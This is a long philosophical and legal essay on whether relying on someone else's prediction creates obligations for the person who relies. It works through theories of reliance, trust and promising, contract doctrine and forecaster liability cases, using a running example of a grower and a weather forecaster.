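# Can relying on another's predictions bind the agent who relies?

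## What does it mean to rely on a prediction, and to be bound?

People often act on predictions that somebody else has made, or on their own expectations of what somebody else will do. A shipping firm picks its route by a weather forecast. A commuter leaves home at ten to eight because her bus has always come at eight. An agent relies on a prediction if she acts on it and would be worse off if it proved false. Moral philosophers and lawyers have written a good deal about what such reliance does to the party relied on, who may come to owe the other something. They have written much less about whether reliance can constrain the later choices of the agent who relies. Whether it can depends largely on what "relying" and "being bound" mean.

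A standard example comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She supposes that Immanuel Kant's neighbours counted on his regular habits as a clock for their own less regular ones. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. In the more familiar version, which appears in *The Metaphysics of Trust*, the citizens of Königsberg set their clocks by the walk Kant took at the same time every day. If Kant stays in with a cold, the clocks run slow, and a neighbour misses an appointment that mattered to her, he has not wronged her. Kelsall's *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) explains that she could fairly complain of betrayal only if Kant had openly or tacitly accepted her dependence on him, but he knew nothing about it.

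Baier does not discuss the reverse case, in which the neighbour buys a good pocket watch and never looks out for Kant again. Kant seems to have no grounds for complaint, since she made no commitment to him and he has lost nothing. But it doesn't follow that her reliance left her entirely free. Before she bought the watch, she would have been foolish to ignore his walks if she wanted to keep her appointments and had no better way of telling the time.

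### What reliance is

The philosopher of action Facundo Alonso, in *What is reliance?* (2014), describes reliance as a cognitive attitude, like belief and unlike desire, that aims to guide thought and action in a way that makes sense given the agent's ends. On this account, to rely on a proposition is to be disposed to deliberate, plan and act on the premise that it is true. In *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020), Alonso gives the example of someone who wants to climb down a rock and wonders whether a piece of rope will hold. If he relies on its holding, he forms the intention to climb down, works out how and acts, all on the premise that the rope will take his weight.

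A person who believed that the rope would hold might act the same way, but belief and reliance are correct under different conditions. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas reliance is correct if it serves the agent's ends, which does not always require truth. For example, a mathematician who assumes a proposition to derive a contradiction relies on it, in Alonso's sense, while thinking it false. The two attitudes therefore need different justifications. On Alonso's account, one is justified in relying on something only if one has a relevant end and good reason to think that relying on it is a means to that end. Where success depends on the truth of what one relies on, as it does with the rope, one must also lack sufficient evidence that it is false. Alonso now suspects that even this condition is too strong, and that a credence above zero might be enough. Belief requires considerably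 more, namely sufficient evidence in its favour.

A person can reasonably rely on something he does not believe. Alonso imagines intending to spend a weekend in Chicago and then learning that airline workers may go on strike. He no longer believes that he will get there, but he does not believe that he won't. He may still rely on being there and buy a ticket, perhaps a refundable one, for Saturday's basketball game. He can also decide to rely on being there for a practical reason, whereas he cannot simply decide to believe that he will be.

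Other philosophers define reliance differently. *The Metaphysics of Trust* treats it as a state of dependence, in which something must happen if the agent is to reach a goal. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* holds that it consists in action, though it agrees with Alonso that reliance answers to practical reasons. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it bears on the question of binding. If an agent can adopt an attitude for practical reasons, she can presumably often drop it for practical reasons too. Dependence can be harder to end. A climber who loses confidence in the rope halfway down may stop planning on its holding, but his life still depends on it. In the sense that matters here, a relying agent both acts on a prediction or expectation and stands to lose if it is false, which excludes the mathematician.

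### Reliance without trust

Reliance does not require trust, so we cannot draw conclusions about reliance from what trust demands. Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will, but one can also rely on habit, on fear, or on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits. In her example, customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they still rely on the shop although they no longer trust it.

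Good will is a disputed criterion for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objection that we trust strangers without presuming their good will. *The Metaphysics of Trust* replaces good will with collaboration. On its account, a person trusts another when each has a part in a common enterprise and the first, in doing her part, relies on the other to do his. Kant and the citizens had no common enterprise, and neither do a householder and the burglar who counts on her being out with the dog. Kelsall denies that trust is a form of reliance at all. Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks Tom and Anna equally fit, but asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but it would be odd to say that she does not trust Anna.

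These accounts disagree about trust, but none of them implies that Kant's neighbours trust him. That matters because some philosophers think that trust binds the person who trusts. Faulkner (2014), in *The practical rationality of trust*, argues that a person who trusts takes on commitments to act in a certain way and to reason from a trust-based view of the situation. If he is right, an agent who relies and also trusts may have less room to reconsider than one who merely relies. But a neighbour who tells the time by Kant's walks has taken no such view of him, so Faulkner's argument does not apply to her.

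Baier's wording also places being let down between being disappointed and being betrayed, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for ignoring this distinction. The category is useful for forecasters because a careless forecast can let a client down even if the forecaster never stopped wishing her well.

### Predictions, promises, intentions and advice

"I'll be at the market at five" may be a prediction, a statement of intention or a promise, and a listener can rely on it in any of these cases. A prediction is a claim about what will happen. If it is false, the predictor was mistaken, but a mistake does not by itself wrong anyone. Kelsall distinguishes predictive expectations, such as those we have of a car, from normative expectations, which we hold people to. A car's owner is frustrated when it breaks down, and she has a grievance if the salesman lied about its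 condition.

A promise gives the listener a normative expectation about the promised act itself. Kelsall takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley the idea that people take on commitments by inviting others to depend on them, explicitly when they promise and implicitly in other cases. For example, someone who answers the question "are there any beers in the fridge?" commits herself to answering honestly. Hawley's commitments come close to what the next pages call obligations, because the other person can hold one to them. By the same reasoning, a predictor who answers a client's question owes her an honest forecast, though not a correct one.

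A statement of intention reports the speaker's present state of mind. A contracts treatise, reproduced by Chest of Books under the heading *Promises And Predictions*, says that this state of mind, if it can be ascertained, "is as much a fact as anything else", so a person can lie now about what they intend to do later. Other people can plan on an intention even when no one has made a promise. In Alonso's Chicago example, a friend plans on Sunday lunch because he expects Alonso to be in town.

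Advice recommends an action to somebody. *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (Hinchman 2012) contrasts trusting a speaker who addresses you with relying on one you merely overhear. The person addressed relies on the speaker's attitude towards her, while the eavesdropper relies only on what the speaker thinks about the matter. Hinchman is writing about testimony in general, but the contrast also shows what advice adds to a bare prediction. A farmer who overhears a forecaster saying that the summer will be dry relies on the forecaster's skill. A client whom the forecaster tells to plant for a dry summer also relies on his having thought about her and her field.

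### The grower and the forecaster

One such client might be a grower who must decide each spring whether to plant barley or beans in her one large field. Barley does better in a dry summer, and beans do better in a wet one. A forecaster who sells seasonal outlooks to farms tells her that he puts the chance of a dry summer at 70 per cent. He adds that he would plant barley in her place, and she plants it.

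A farmer who hears that there is a 70 per cent chance of a dry summer need not believe that the summer will be dry, but she can still plan on it. On Alonso's conditions she may well be justified, since she wants a good crop, has reason to think that planning for drought will help her get one, and lacks sufficient evidence that the summer will be wet. She relies on both the weather and the forecaster's competence and honesty, but only the forecaster could owe her anything.

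Cases like this have up to three roles: the agent who relies, the predictor, and the agent whose conduct is predicted. Here the grower relies, the forecaster predicts, and nobody fills the third role because the prediction is about a summer, not an agent's conduct. Kant filled the third role without knowing it, and his neighbours filled the other two. They predicted from his habits when he would appear and set their clocks by it. A person who announces his own plans is both the predictor and the agent whose conduct is predicted.

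The grower can also be in the third role, that of the person whose conduct someone else counts on. Suppose the forecaster also sells seed. He expects her to follow his advice, so he buys barley seed before she has ordered any. He is now both predictor and relying agent. (Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, also concerns a choice that a predictor has already forecast and acted on.) Since she relies on his forecast and he relies on her order, "reliance binds" has no definite meaning here until we specify whose reliance binds whom.

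### Four senses of "bound"

One also has to say in what sense the agent is bound. An *obligation* is something that an agent owes to a particular party, who is wronged if the agent does not do it. The forecaster plausibly has one. Clark (2024), a doctoral thesis on trustworthiness, describes an obligation that arises when someone offers her reliability to another as a reason for action. A forecaster who sells outlooks to farms makes such an offer, but Kant never did. Why the offer should create an obligation is a question for theories of promising. The grower owes the forecaster his fee, but nothing in the story so far means that she also owes it to him to plant barley.

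A *rational requirement* is what an agent must choose, given its aims and beliefs, on pain of irrationality. The agent owes it to no one. Some invented figures help here. Say that barley earns the grower 100 in a dry summer and 40 in a wet one, and that beans earn her 60 and 90. If she accepts the forecaster's 70 per cent, her expected earnings are:

- barley: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82
- beans: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69

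If all she wants is the highest expected earnings, she must plant barley. But that requirement lasts only as long as the beliefs behind it. The two crops have equal expected earnings when the chance of a dry summer is five in nine, or about 56 per cent. If better information lowers that chance to 50 per cent before she plants, barley is worth 70 and beans 75, so the same aim now requires beans.

A *commitment* is an undertaking or arrangement that settles a later choice in advance. An ordinary intention partly does this. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, describes how an intention settles a matter in the agent's mind, so she stops weighing it, looks for means, and sets aside conflicting options. But she can still reopen the matter. The grower would settle her choice more firmly if she told a contractor in January to sow whichever crop the forecast favours, and then went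 abroad until May.

*Lock-in* is a loss of usable alternatives that does not change the agent's rights or duties. After ten years with the same forecaster, the grower has stopped keeping her own rainfall records, and the neighbour who used to advise her has retired. She would wrong nobody by dropping the forecaster, but she has no one else to ask.

The grower can be bound in one of these senses without being bound in another. Suppose she is locked in, with nowhere else to get forecasts, and her forecaster has become no better than a coin toss. If dry and wet summers are equally common, she does best to plant beans every year and ignore him, so being locked in does not make it rational to follow him. Or suppose she left her instructions in January and a much better outlook in March favours beans. Her instructions will still lead to barley being planted, although she now has more reason to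 plant beans. Or suppose she promised the forecaster a field of barley because he wanted to show it to other clients. She then owes him barley even in a year when beans would pay better. Whether it would also be irrational to break her promise depends on whether keeping it is, or ought to be, among her aims, which is an old dispute in moral philosophy.

The senses affect one another. Lock-in reduces the options among which a rational agent has to choose. A commitment to someone else, such as a promise, normally creates an obligation. But the grower gave her January instructions for her own convenience, so they create no obligation to the forecaster. If she phones from abroad in March and tells the contractor to sow beans, the forecaster may think her unwise, but he has no grounds for complaint.

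## Why does reliance usually bind the party relied on?

The grower can change her mind without wronging the forecaster, but if he went back on something he had told her, she might well have a complaint against him. A common explanation is that she was counting on him and he had given her reason to. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for promises, where one person (the promisor) clearly comes to owe something to another (the promisee). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) uses "expectation theories" for accounts on which the promisor's obligation comes from what the promise leads the promisee to expect. It sorts these theories by whether they require the promisee to feel assured, to rely, or to trust.

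### Reliance and assurance

Suppose the grower has planted beans. A late frost will kill the young plants unless she covers them the evening before. The forecaster promises to ring her if he sees a frost coming, so she sends back the frost alarm she was renting. He sees a frost coming but doesn't ring, and she loses the crop. On a reliance theory, he wronged her because she gave up the alarm in reliance on what he said. Neil MacCormick (1972) and P. S. Atiyah (1981) defended theories of this kind. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, places both in a tradition that arguably goes back to Jeremy Bentham.

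But suppose she believed him and kept the alarm anyway, because she had already paid for the month. It wakes her, she covers the beans and she loses nothing. He still seems to have broken his word to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliance theories as requiring actual loss or harm, and by that account he did her no wrong. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood, 2011) interprets the best-known recent version, Judith Jarvis Thomson's, more generously. On this reading, the promisor invites the promisee to rely on him, and his obligation begins when she accepts the invitation or at least does not reject it. The paper dismisses a version in which the obligation begins only once she actually relies on him, because people could then break any promise that nobody had acted on yet.

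T. M. Scanlon avoids the difficulty by appealing to people's interest in being assured. The grower may want to know that somebody will ring even if knowing doesn't change what she does. On Scanlon's theory, the forecaster wrongs her if he gives her this assurance and then fails to ring, whatever she did with her alarm. As Passi (2023) summarises the justification in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, promisees have no reason to reject a principle that secures the assurance they value, and promisors have no reason to reject it because it is useful to be able to give binding assurances.

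### The forecaster under Principle F

Scanlon calls his principle Principle F, and it covers more than promises. As van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, sets it out, it has six conditions:

1. A voluntarily and intentionally gets B to expect A to do X, unless B consents to A's not doing it.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has given it.
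4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that she does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.

If all six hold, A must do X unless B consents to its not being done or A has some special justification.

Now suppose that the forecaster only makes a prediction. He tells the grower on Tuesday that there will be a frost on Thursday night. She spends Thursday covering her beans, and the night is mild. He intentionally led her to expect a frost, he knew that she wanted to be sure of it, and both of them understood what he was doing. But the first condition of Principle F fails, because it concerns expectations about what A will do, and a frost is not something the forecaster does. He was not obliged to make his prediction come true, though he may have owed her an honest and careful forecast.

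Things are different if he tells her, "If I see a frost coming this month, I'll ring you by six." This satisfies the first condition, because he chose to say it and meant her to expect a call unless she told him not to bother. (Kant's walks never satisfied it, because he did not mean his neighbours to expect anything.) The second condition is met because the forecaster knows she wants the assurance: she has told him that she lies awake worrying about her beans. The third requires him to be speaking in order to reassure her and to have good reason to think he has succeeded, which he has if she answers that she will sleep better now.

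The remaining conditions make the transaction open. She understands why he is telling her, he means her to understand it, and each knows that the other knows. If he had instead left on his desk a list of clients to ring, with her name on it, and she had read it without realising that he wanted her to, she might expect the call just as confidently. But she would not know his intentions, so that condition would not be met.

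So if he sees a frost coming, he must ring her. If he doesn't bother to, he wrongs her, even if her alarm wakes her in time. If he looks at the charts and sees no frost coming, he doesn't break his undertaking by not ringing, because he only said he would ring if he saw one. His obligation ends if she tells him in the second week that she has sold the field and he no longer needs to ring.

### Assurance without a promise

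Some critics think that Principle F's conditions are too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar general worry about expectation theories. If promising is only a way of producing expectations, it is hard to distinguish from advising or warning, which forecasters also do. Friedrich and Southwood give the example of Gazza, who sincerely tells the barman Wilko that he would turn down a job in Wagga Wagga. If Gazza then gets the offer and changes his mind, he may owe it to Wilko to say so, but Friedrich and Southwood think it would be preposterous to hold that he owes it to Wilko to stay.

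Lewinsohn gives a more detailed case. Jacob is in his last year of high school, and his father is afraid that he will enlist. Jacob reassures him without promising anything. He recites his objections to the war, mentions his shin splints, and reveals that he has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. Later the relationship ends, he finds boots that would protect his legs, and a friend dies horribly on the battlefield. He prepares to enlist. If Jacob had promised not to enlist, he would owe it to his father not to. Lewinsohn thinks that without a promise he doesn't owe his father this, though he seems to have met all of Scanlon's conditions.

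A defender of Scanlon might point to the words about consent in the first condition. Jacob led his father to expect that he would not enlist, but he never suggested that, whatever happened to his reasons, he would stay at home unless his father agreed to his going. Lewinsohn replies with the case of Jonah, an observant Jew whose father fears that he will choose a secular college. Jonah says that he would much rather attend a yeshiva college, and that a revered rabbi has also announced that Jewish law forbids anyone to enrol in a secular one without parental consent. So his father expects that, even if Jonah's preferences change, he will not enrol in a secular college without consent. But the rabbi turns out to be wrong about the law, Jonah's preferences change, and he enrols. He seems no more obliged to his father than Jacob was. Lewinsohn concludes that the principle can exclude such cases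 only if A must lead B to expect X by promising it. But then the principle adds nothing to the familiar rule that people should keep their promises.

All this rests on judgments about cases, and a committed defender could insist that Jacob does owe it to his father to stay at home. But how this applies to forecasters does not depend on whether he does.

Suppose he says, "I'm always up at that hour, and I ring all my clients when there's a frost." The grower may be as sure that he will ring as if he had promised to, but he has only described his habits. On Lewinsohn's view, he owes her the call only if his words amount to a promise, as "I will ring you" can in the right setting.

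### The circularity objection

Another objection concerns how a promise reassures anyone. Passi imagines wanting to sell you a horse. If he needs the money and has turned down five other buyers for your sake, he can tell you so, and you have grounds to expect the sale. But people often promise when they have no such reasons to cite. The forecaster gains nothing by ringing and would rather be in bed. Why should the grower expect him to ring just because he says "I promise"? The natural answer is that he is now obliged to, but on Scanlon's theory he is obliged only if she expects him to.

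Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, whom van Roojen quotes, spell out the steps. Applied to the grower, they are:

1. Before Principle F can assure her that the forecaster will ring, it must oblige him to ring.
2. Before it can oblige him to ring, she must expect that he will.
3. To expect that he will, she must already be assured of it.
4. So she must get her assurance by some other means.

Scanlon had already replied to an earlier version of the objection. On his analysis, "I promise to be there at ten o'clock" has the same effect as "I will be there at ten o'clock. Trust me." The speaker claims to have an intention and clearly wants the listener to believe him, in circumstances where the truth of that belief matters to her. He also indicates that, once he has reason to think she believes him, he would consider it wrong not to turn up. If this is right, the grower has some grounds for relying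 on the forecaster, because he has told her what he intends and shown that he would treat her confidence as a reason to do it.

Kolodny and Wallace had read this reply and still thought that the grower needed another source of assurance. They find it in the social practice of promising. A promisor benefits from the practice because it lets him give assurances, so fairness requires him to do his part in keeping it up. That obligation does not depend on what the grower expects, so it can give her a reason to expect the call. Principle F then adds an obligation to her in particular. They need this addition to explain why only the grower can demand an apology or forgive him for breaking the promise. If he had merely taken unfair advantage of the practice, everyone who supports it would have the same complaint.

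Van Roojen thinks that Scanlon's reply contained nearly everything it needed. Principle F doesn't require any of its conditions to hold before the others, so they can all come to hold at once, when the forecaster and the grower both recognise what he is doing. The real difficulty is about evidence, because her belief that he will ring seems to be justified only if she holds it. Van Roojen argues that this reasoning, though it looks like wishful thinking, has the same structure as other reasoning that is perfectly respectable. He adds that theories based on a practice have a circularity problem too. If promises bind only where there is already a practice of keeping them, the people who started the practice must have been mistaken in thinking they had to keep theirs.

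*Scanlon on Promising* argues that every attempt to reduce promise-breaking to disappointed expectations reaches a logical impasse. The objection is strongest where the listener has only the promise to go on. It is much weaker against a duty to forecast with care, because the grower can judge a forecaster's skill from his past forecasts before he owes her anything.

### Promises as invitations to trust

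Friedrich and Southwood propose that a promisor invites the promisee to trust him. In their example, Albert has been unfaithful to his wife, Berta, and promises to be faithful from now on. If she accepts the invitation, or at least does not reject it, he owes it to her not to betray the trust he invited. To trust him in this sense, she must have some faith in his character, but she need not feel sure of him. Even if she tells him that she isn't convinced but will give him one last chance, he still has to keep his promise. The circle is therefore less of a problem here, since his obligation depends on her accepting the invitation and not on her expecting him to succeed.

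Friedrich and Southwood argue against Thomson's reliance theory with a case of two prisoners on death row who need each other's help to escape. Each invites the other to rely on him, and each accepts, though neither has any opinion of the other's character. Then one says he is not going through with it, before the other has done anything in reliance. They think his announcement ends his obligation. A promisor, by contrast, can warn the promisee or offer her compensation, but normally only she can release him.

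If they are right, a forecaster who merely invited the grower to rely on his frost calls in May can withdraw by telling her in April, while she still has her alarm. If he promised her the calls, she is entitled to insist on them. The prisoners may not be a clean example, since each could naturally be said to have promised to help the other. But the distinction between ending an arrangement by notice and needing the other party's release is useful even if the example fails.

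Friedrich and Southwood also explain why ordinary predictions do not turn into promises, even though the speaker often wants the listener's trust. When Lena tells Keith that she is going to Sweden in May, she invites him to trust that she is in a position to know. He may hold her to high standards as a source of information, but she does not have to go. Similarly, a forecaster who tells a grower "There'll be a frost, trust me" is asking her to trust his grounds for saying so. If he tells her "I'll ring you, trust me", he is asking her to trust him to do it.

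### Promising as a power

Other philosophers think that a promise can bind the promisor without producing any expectation or reliance. On their view, promising is a normative power, an ability to create an obligation by communicating that one is doing so. H. L. A. Hart held that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in some matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several explanations for why people have this power. Joseph Raz appeals to the control it gives them over their lives and the cooperation it makes possible. David Owens thinks that people often want authority over what others do for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I can require you to drive me, and I may value that apart from knowing how I will get home. Seana Shiffrin argues that people need the power in order to have special relationships on terms of equal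 respect.

The power theories do well with promises that nobody believes, although David Hume found the idea that an act of will could create an obligation as mysterious as transubstantiation. In Passi's example, the unreliable Abe promises to help an artist install a work at an exhibition. The artist wants his help and accepts, but doesn't expect him to come. Over the following weeks Abe turns up on time to look at the work, and the artist begins to count on him and does not pay anyone else. If Abe then stays at home, he wrongs the artist in particular. But Principle F did not apply when Abe made the promise, because the artist did not yet expect him to come. Passi proposes that a promisor assures the promisee of something about their moral relation, namely that he will wrong her if he does not perform. The artist could believe that from the start. Passi adds that the promisee must freely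 accept, since otherwise people could acquire promises they never wanted.

Friedrich and Southwood object that giving someone authority over a decision is different from making them a promise, since someone can do either without the other. Henry gives the matchmaker Indira absolute authority to choose his wife and then ignores her choice. She may call him foolish, they say, but he has not wronged her as he would have if he had promised to marry whomever she chose. When Emily promises her dying husband that she will make peace with their daughter, she can hardly be giving him authority over a decision he will not live to supervise. This case is also awkward for reliance theories, because he will not be making any plans that depend on her promise.

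On the power theories, then, reliance does not oblige even the forecaster to ring. He would still owe the grower the call if she had never relied on it, though her reliance may explain why she wanted his promise and may make his breaking it much worse for her.

### When the law enforces a promise

In law, the grower's reliance can matter more. A promise given for nothing does not normally make a contract, because the promisee must give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The forecaster's free offer to ring therefore fails as a contract. As H2O's *Promissory estoppel* explains, an American plaintiff can argue for enforcement on other grounds as well. One is section 90 of the Second Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The text, which H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* reproduces, has four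 elements:

- **A promise.** "I'll ring you if I see a frost coming" qualifies. "There will be a frost on Thursday" does not.
- **Foreseeable reliance.** The promisor should reasonably expect the promise to induce action or forbearance, by the promisee or by a third person. The forecaster should expect the grower to stop watching for frost herself, and perhaps her contractor to stop as well.
- **Actual reliance.** The promise must in fact induce such action or forbearance. The grower satisfies this if she sends back the alarm because of what he said, but not if she keeps it and carries on as before.
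- **Injustice.** The promise is binding only if there is no other way to avoid injustice than to enforce it.

Even then the court may limit the remedy as justice requires, so she may not recover everything that a call would have saved her. The section makes an exception for charitable subscriptions and marriage settlements, which can bind without proof that anyone relied on them. Otherwise the section is closer to the reliance theory than to Scanlon's, since a grower who was glad of the assurance but did not rely on it has no claim.

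English law gives reliance a smaller role. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year and did not pay. She sued on the promise and lost in the Court of Appeal. LawTeacher's *Combe v Combe* explains that she had not applied for maintenance, but he had never asked her to refrain, so this did not count as consideration for his promise. Lord Justice Denning held that promissory estoppel "does not create new causes of action" and only prevents people from insisting on their strict legal rights when that would be unjust. Lord Justice Birkett adopted the husband's counsel's description of the principle as a shield and not a sword. The case is still good law, according to LawTeacher's note, which was updated in March 2026.

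If the forecaster told the grower that she need not pay his fee until after the harvest, and she spent the money on seed, he could not then insist on payment in June. The principle would give her a defence, but she could not use it to sue him for failing to make the free calls.

### When a forecast makes its author liable

A forecaster who promises nothing can still be liable to those who rely on him. According to the treatise at Chest of Books, promises and predictions differ in how far a hearer is justified in relying on them. So when someone relies on a forecast that carries no promise and suffers a loss, courts look at how the forecaster made it, what he knew, and whether he owed that person a duty.

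A 1976 English Court of Appeal case between Esso and Philip Mardon illustrates this. According to Estates Gazette's *Esso Petroleum Co Ltd v Mardon*, Esso had estimated that a planned filling station in Southport would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its second year. The local planners then required Esso to build the station back to front, with the pumps out of sight of the main street, but Esso did not revise its estimate. Mardon, a prospective tenant, thought 100,000 to 150,000 gallons was more realistic, but he deferred to a local manager with forty years in the trade. In its first fifteen months the station sold 78,000 gallons and lost £5,800.

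Lord Denning, the judge from *Combe v Combe*, agreed that Esso had not guaranteed sales of 200,000 gallons. But Esso had special knowledge and skill, and in his view it had warranted that it had made the estimate with reasonable care, which it had not done. He held that Esso would be liable for a negligent statement even without that warranty. He measured the damages by what Mardon had lost, not by what Mardon would have earned if the forecast had been right. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who carelessly misread his charts might have to make good the grower's losses, but he would not have to pay her the profits she would have made if his forecast had been right.

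Mardon's reliance on Esso's estimate did not oblige him to stay at the station. He gave notice in July 1964, after seeing how wrong the estimate was, and then stayed on under a new lease at a lower rent. His duties to Esso as its tenant came from the lease, not the estimate. Lord Denning held Esso responsible for his losses both before and after the new lease.

American law on private weather forecasters is less settled. Klein and Pielke (2002), in *Bad Weather?*, found no published decision on whether a client could recover from such a forecaster for an inaccurate forecast, so they reasoned from cases about other kinds of prediction. They concluded that a client could sue if the forecaster did not use the care of a reasonably prudent meteorologist, she relied on the forecast, and it was a substantial factor in her loss. She could also sue for fraud if he knowingly made a false forecast to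 get her to act and she justifiably relied on it. But a forecaster is not liable just because he is wrong. If the grower plants barley on an honest and competent forecast of a 70 per cent chance of a dry summer, and it rains until September, she has no claim.

Whether a forecaster is liable also depends on who relied on the forecast. Klein and Pielke describe a case in which a man watched The Weather Channel before going out in his boat, and drowned when a storm threw him overboard. The court held that the broadcaster owed no duty to its viewers at large, reasoning that such a duty might extend to every builder who poured concrete after hearing a forecast of dry weather. Baum, in *Legal Implications of Forecasting*, finds that courts have rejected claims over bad forecasts because the forecaster had no duty to the person harmed, because the government was immune, or because the weather is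 uncertain.

One judge did hold a public forecaster liable for the reliance it had induced. In November 1980 a storm with 80-knot winds killed fishermen on Georges Bank, off New England. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that a wind sensor on a government weather buoy had been broken, and that Judge Joseph Tauro found the government liable for failing to repair it because its sophisticated forecasts had induced commercial fishermen to rely on them. The First Circuit (1986), the federal appeals court for the region, rejected his reasoning that merely offering a weather service amounted to accepting liability. LexPlug's *Honour Brown v. United States* says the court treated decisions about the quality of the service as policy judgments for which the government was immune, and held that public reliance did not remove that immunity.

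A separate opinion in the First Circuit's *Honour Brown v. United States* also favoured reversal, but it preserved a narrower duty from an earlier Supreme Court case, Indian Towing. Under that duty, a government body that provides a particular component of a service and induces reliance on that component must take due care to keep it in working order. The fishermen's case is a poor guide to the grower's because, as WeatherWise points out, private forecasters have no sovereign immunity.

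### Which way the duty runs

None of these theories or doctrines treats the grower's reliance on the forecaster as giving him a claim against her. She can refuse his promise, hold him to it or let him off. If she rents another alarm and stops answering his calls, he may feel slighted, but she has not broken a commitment. She can normally end his obligation just by telling him not to bother, so it can hardly oblige her to keep relying on him. When two people rely on each other, as the prisoners do, any duty either has comes from the other's reliance on him.

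Margaret Gilbert's theory of promising comes closest to an exception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a promise is a joint commitment that promisor and promisee make by openly expressing their readiness, and each must then do what he can to promote it. On this view the grower may also be committed to something, perhaps to leaving her phone switched on. But her commitment would come from the readiness she expressed, so it would be the same if she had kept her alarm and never relied on the forecaster.

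These accounts therefore give no direct reason to think that relying on a prediction binds the person who relies on it. If the grower owes the forecaster anything beyond his fee, it must be because of something else, such as a benefit she has accepted from him or an expectation she has encouraged him to act on.

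## What can put the relying agent under an obligation?

So far, the grower's reliance on the forecaster has given her claims against him and no duties except to pay his fee. Other things can put her under a duty, and because she will often be relying on someone when they do, it is easy to mistake her reliance for the source of the duty.

Black (2004), in *Reliance and Obligation*, looks for a similar mistake about the party relied on. He asks whether one person's reliance on another is a necessary condition of the other's moral obligation, a sufficient condition, a necessary part of a sufficient condition, or an independent necessary part of one. He concludes that only the third relation holds, and that it holds trivially. As a made-up example of a trivial relation, suppose that if the moon is full, the forecaster must ring the grower. This supposition and the full moon together imply that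 he must ring her, but the supposition alone does not. The full moon is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient condition for his obligation, even though we wouldn't say that the moon obliged him. Black still thinks there is reason to consider reliance in morality and law, partly because it is a fairly reliable indicator of obligation.

The same tests apply to the relying agent. If the grower has a duty, we can ask whether she would still have it had she not relied on anything, and whether she could have relied just as much without having the duty. We can start with the simple case in which she pays for the outlook, the forecaster recommends barley, and she plants it.

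The forecaster's recommendation leaves the grower free to choose what to plant. Faulkner (2014), in *The Moral Obligations of Trust*, describes a distinction between commanding and counselling. Someone who counsels gives reasons for an act and leaves the other person to decide. Faulkner does think a hearer can affront a speaker by disbelieving him or by treating what he says as just more evidence to weigh. So the forecaster might be offended if the grower checks everything he tells her against her own barometer. But his complaint would be that she didn't take his word, and he would have the same complaint whichever crop she planted.

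### Accepting a benefit

In another version of the case, a dozen farms in the valley each keep a rain gauge and read it at seven every morning. The forecaster turns their readings into a free outlook, and the farms have a rule that anyone who uses it must keep a gauge. The grower uses the outlook but keeps no gauge. Her neighbours may well feel that she is taking advantage of them.

H. L. A. Hart described the principle they could appeal to. In a passage that *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* quotes, he says that when people restrict their liberty by the rules of a joint enterprise, those who have submitted to the restrictions have a right to similar submission from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into the principle of fair play, which requires a person to do her part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits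 or used its opportunities to further her interests. Under that principle, the grower ought to keep a gauge.

*Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* adds that people who take part in such a scheme owe a contribution because they benefit, and have a claim to the benefits because they contribute. This helps to identify whom the grower would wrong. She owes her readings to the people who get up at seven to take theirs. She owes them to the forecaster only if he too is contributing his work, not because he made the forecast.

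Robert Nozick objected that people could use such a principle to impose duties on anyone they chose to benefit. In his best-known example, 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to run it. Your turn comes after 138 days, during which you have sometimes opened your window to enjoy the music or laugh at a story. Nozick thinks you surely don't have to take it, since the entertainment may not be worth a day of your time, and even if it is, you may prefer to spend the day on something else. You also owe nothing to a man who thrusts a good book into your hands and then demands payment. Similarly, if the valley's farmers broadcast the outlook from a loudspeaker that the grower can hear from her field, they can't make her keep a gauge just because she has heard it.

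A common reply is that the principle creates an obligation only when the beneficiary accepts the benefits. Arneson (2011) reports the philosopher A. John Simmons's view that she must accept them freely, or at least willingly and knowingly. According to *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, someone can accept or reject a benefit in this sense even if nobody can prevent her from receiving it. So the grower owes nothing for overhearing the loudspeaker. But if she knows where the figures come from and stops her tractor every morning to write them down, she has accepted the benefit, and her neighbours have a fair complaint if she won't keep a gauge.

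Some defenders of the principle think that acceptance matters less. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, points out that people receive public goods whether or not they accept them, so declining one doesn't have the same implications as declining something that others could withhold. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* notes that, for Klosko, the principle can bind people who haven't accepted the benefits if they need them for a satisfactory life. National defence more plausibly meets that condition than a seasonal outlook does.

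Even someone who has accepted a benefit may not owe the usual contribution. Arneson considers cases where following a scheme's rules would burden a person and benefit nobody. One example is an inefficient scheme for rationing water to keep a town's reservoir clean. He thinks it isn't unfair to use the good in such a case without contributing. If there is already a gauge on the other side of the grower's hedge and hers would add nothing, she could use the outlook without installing one.

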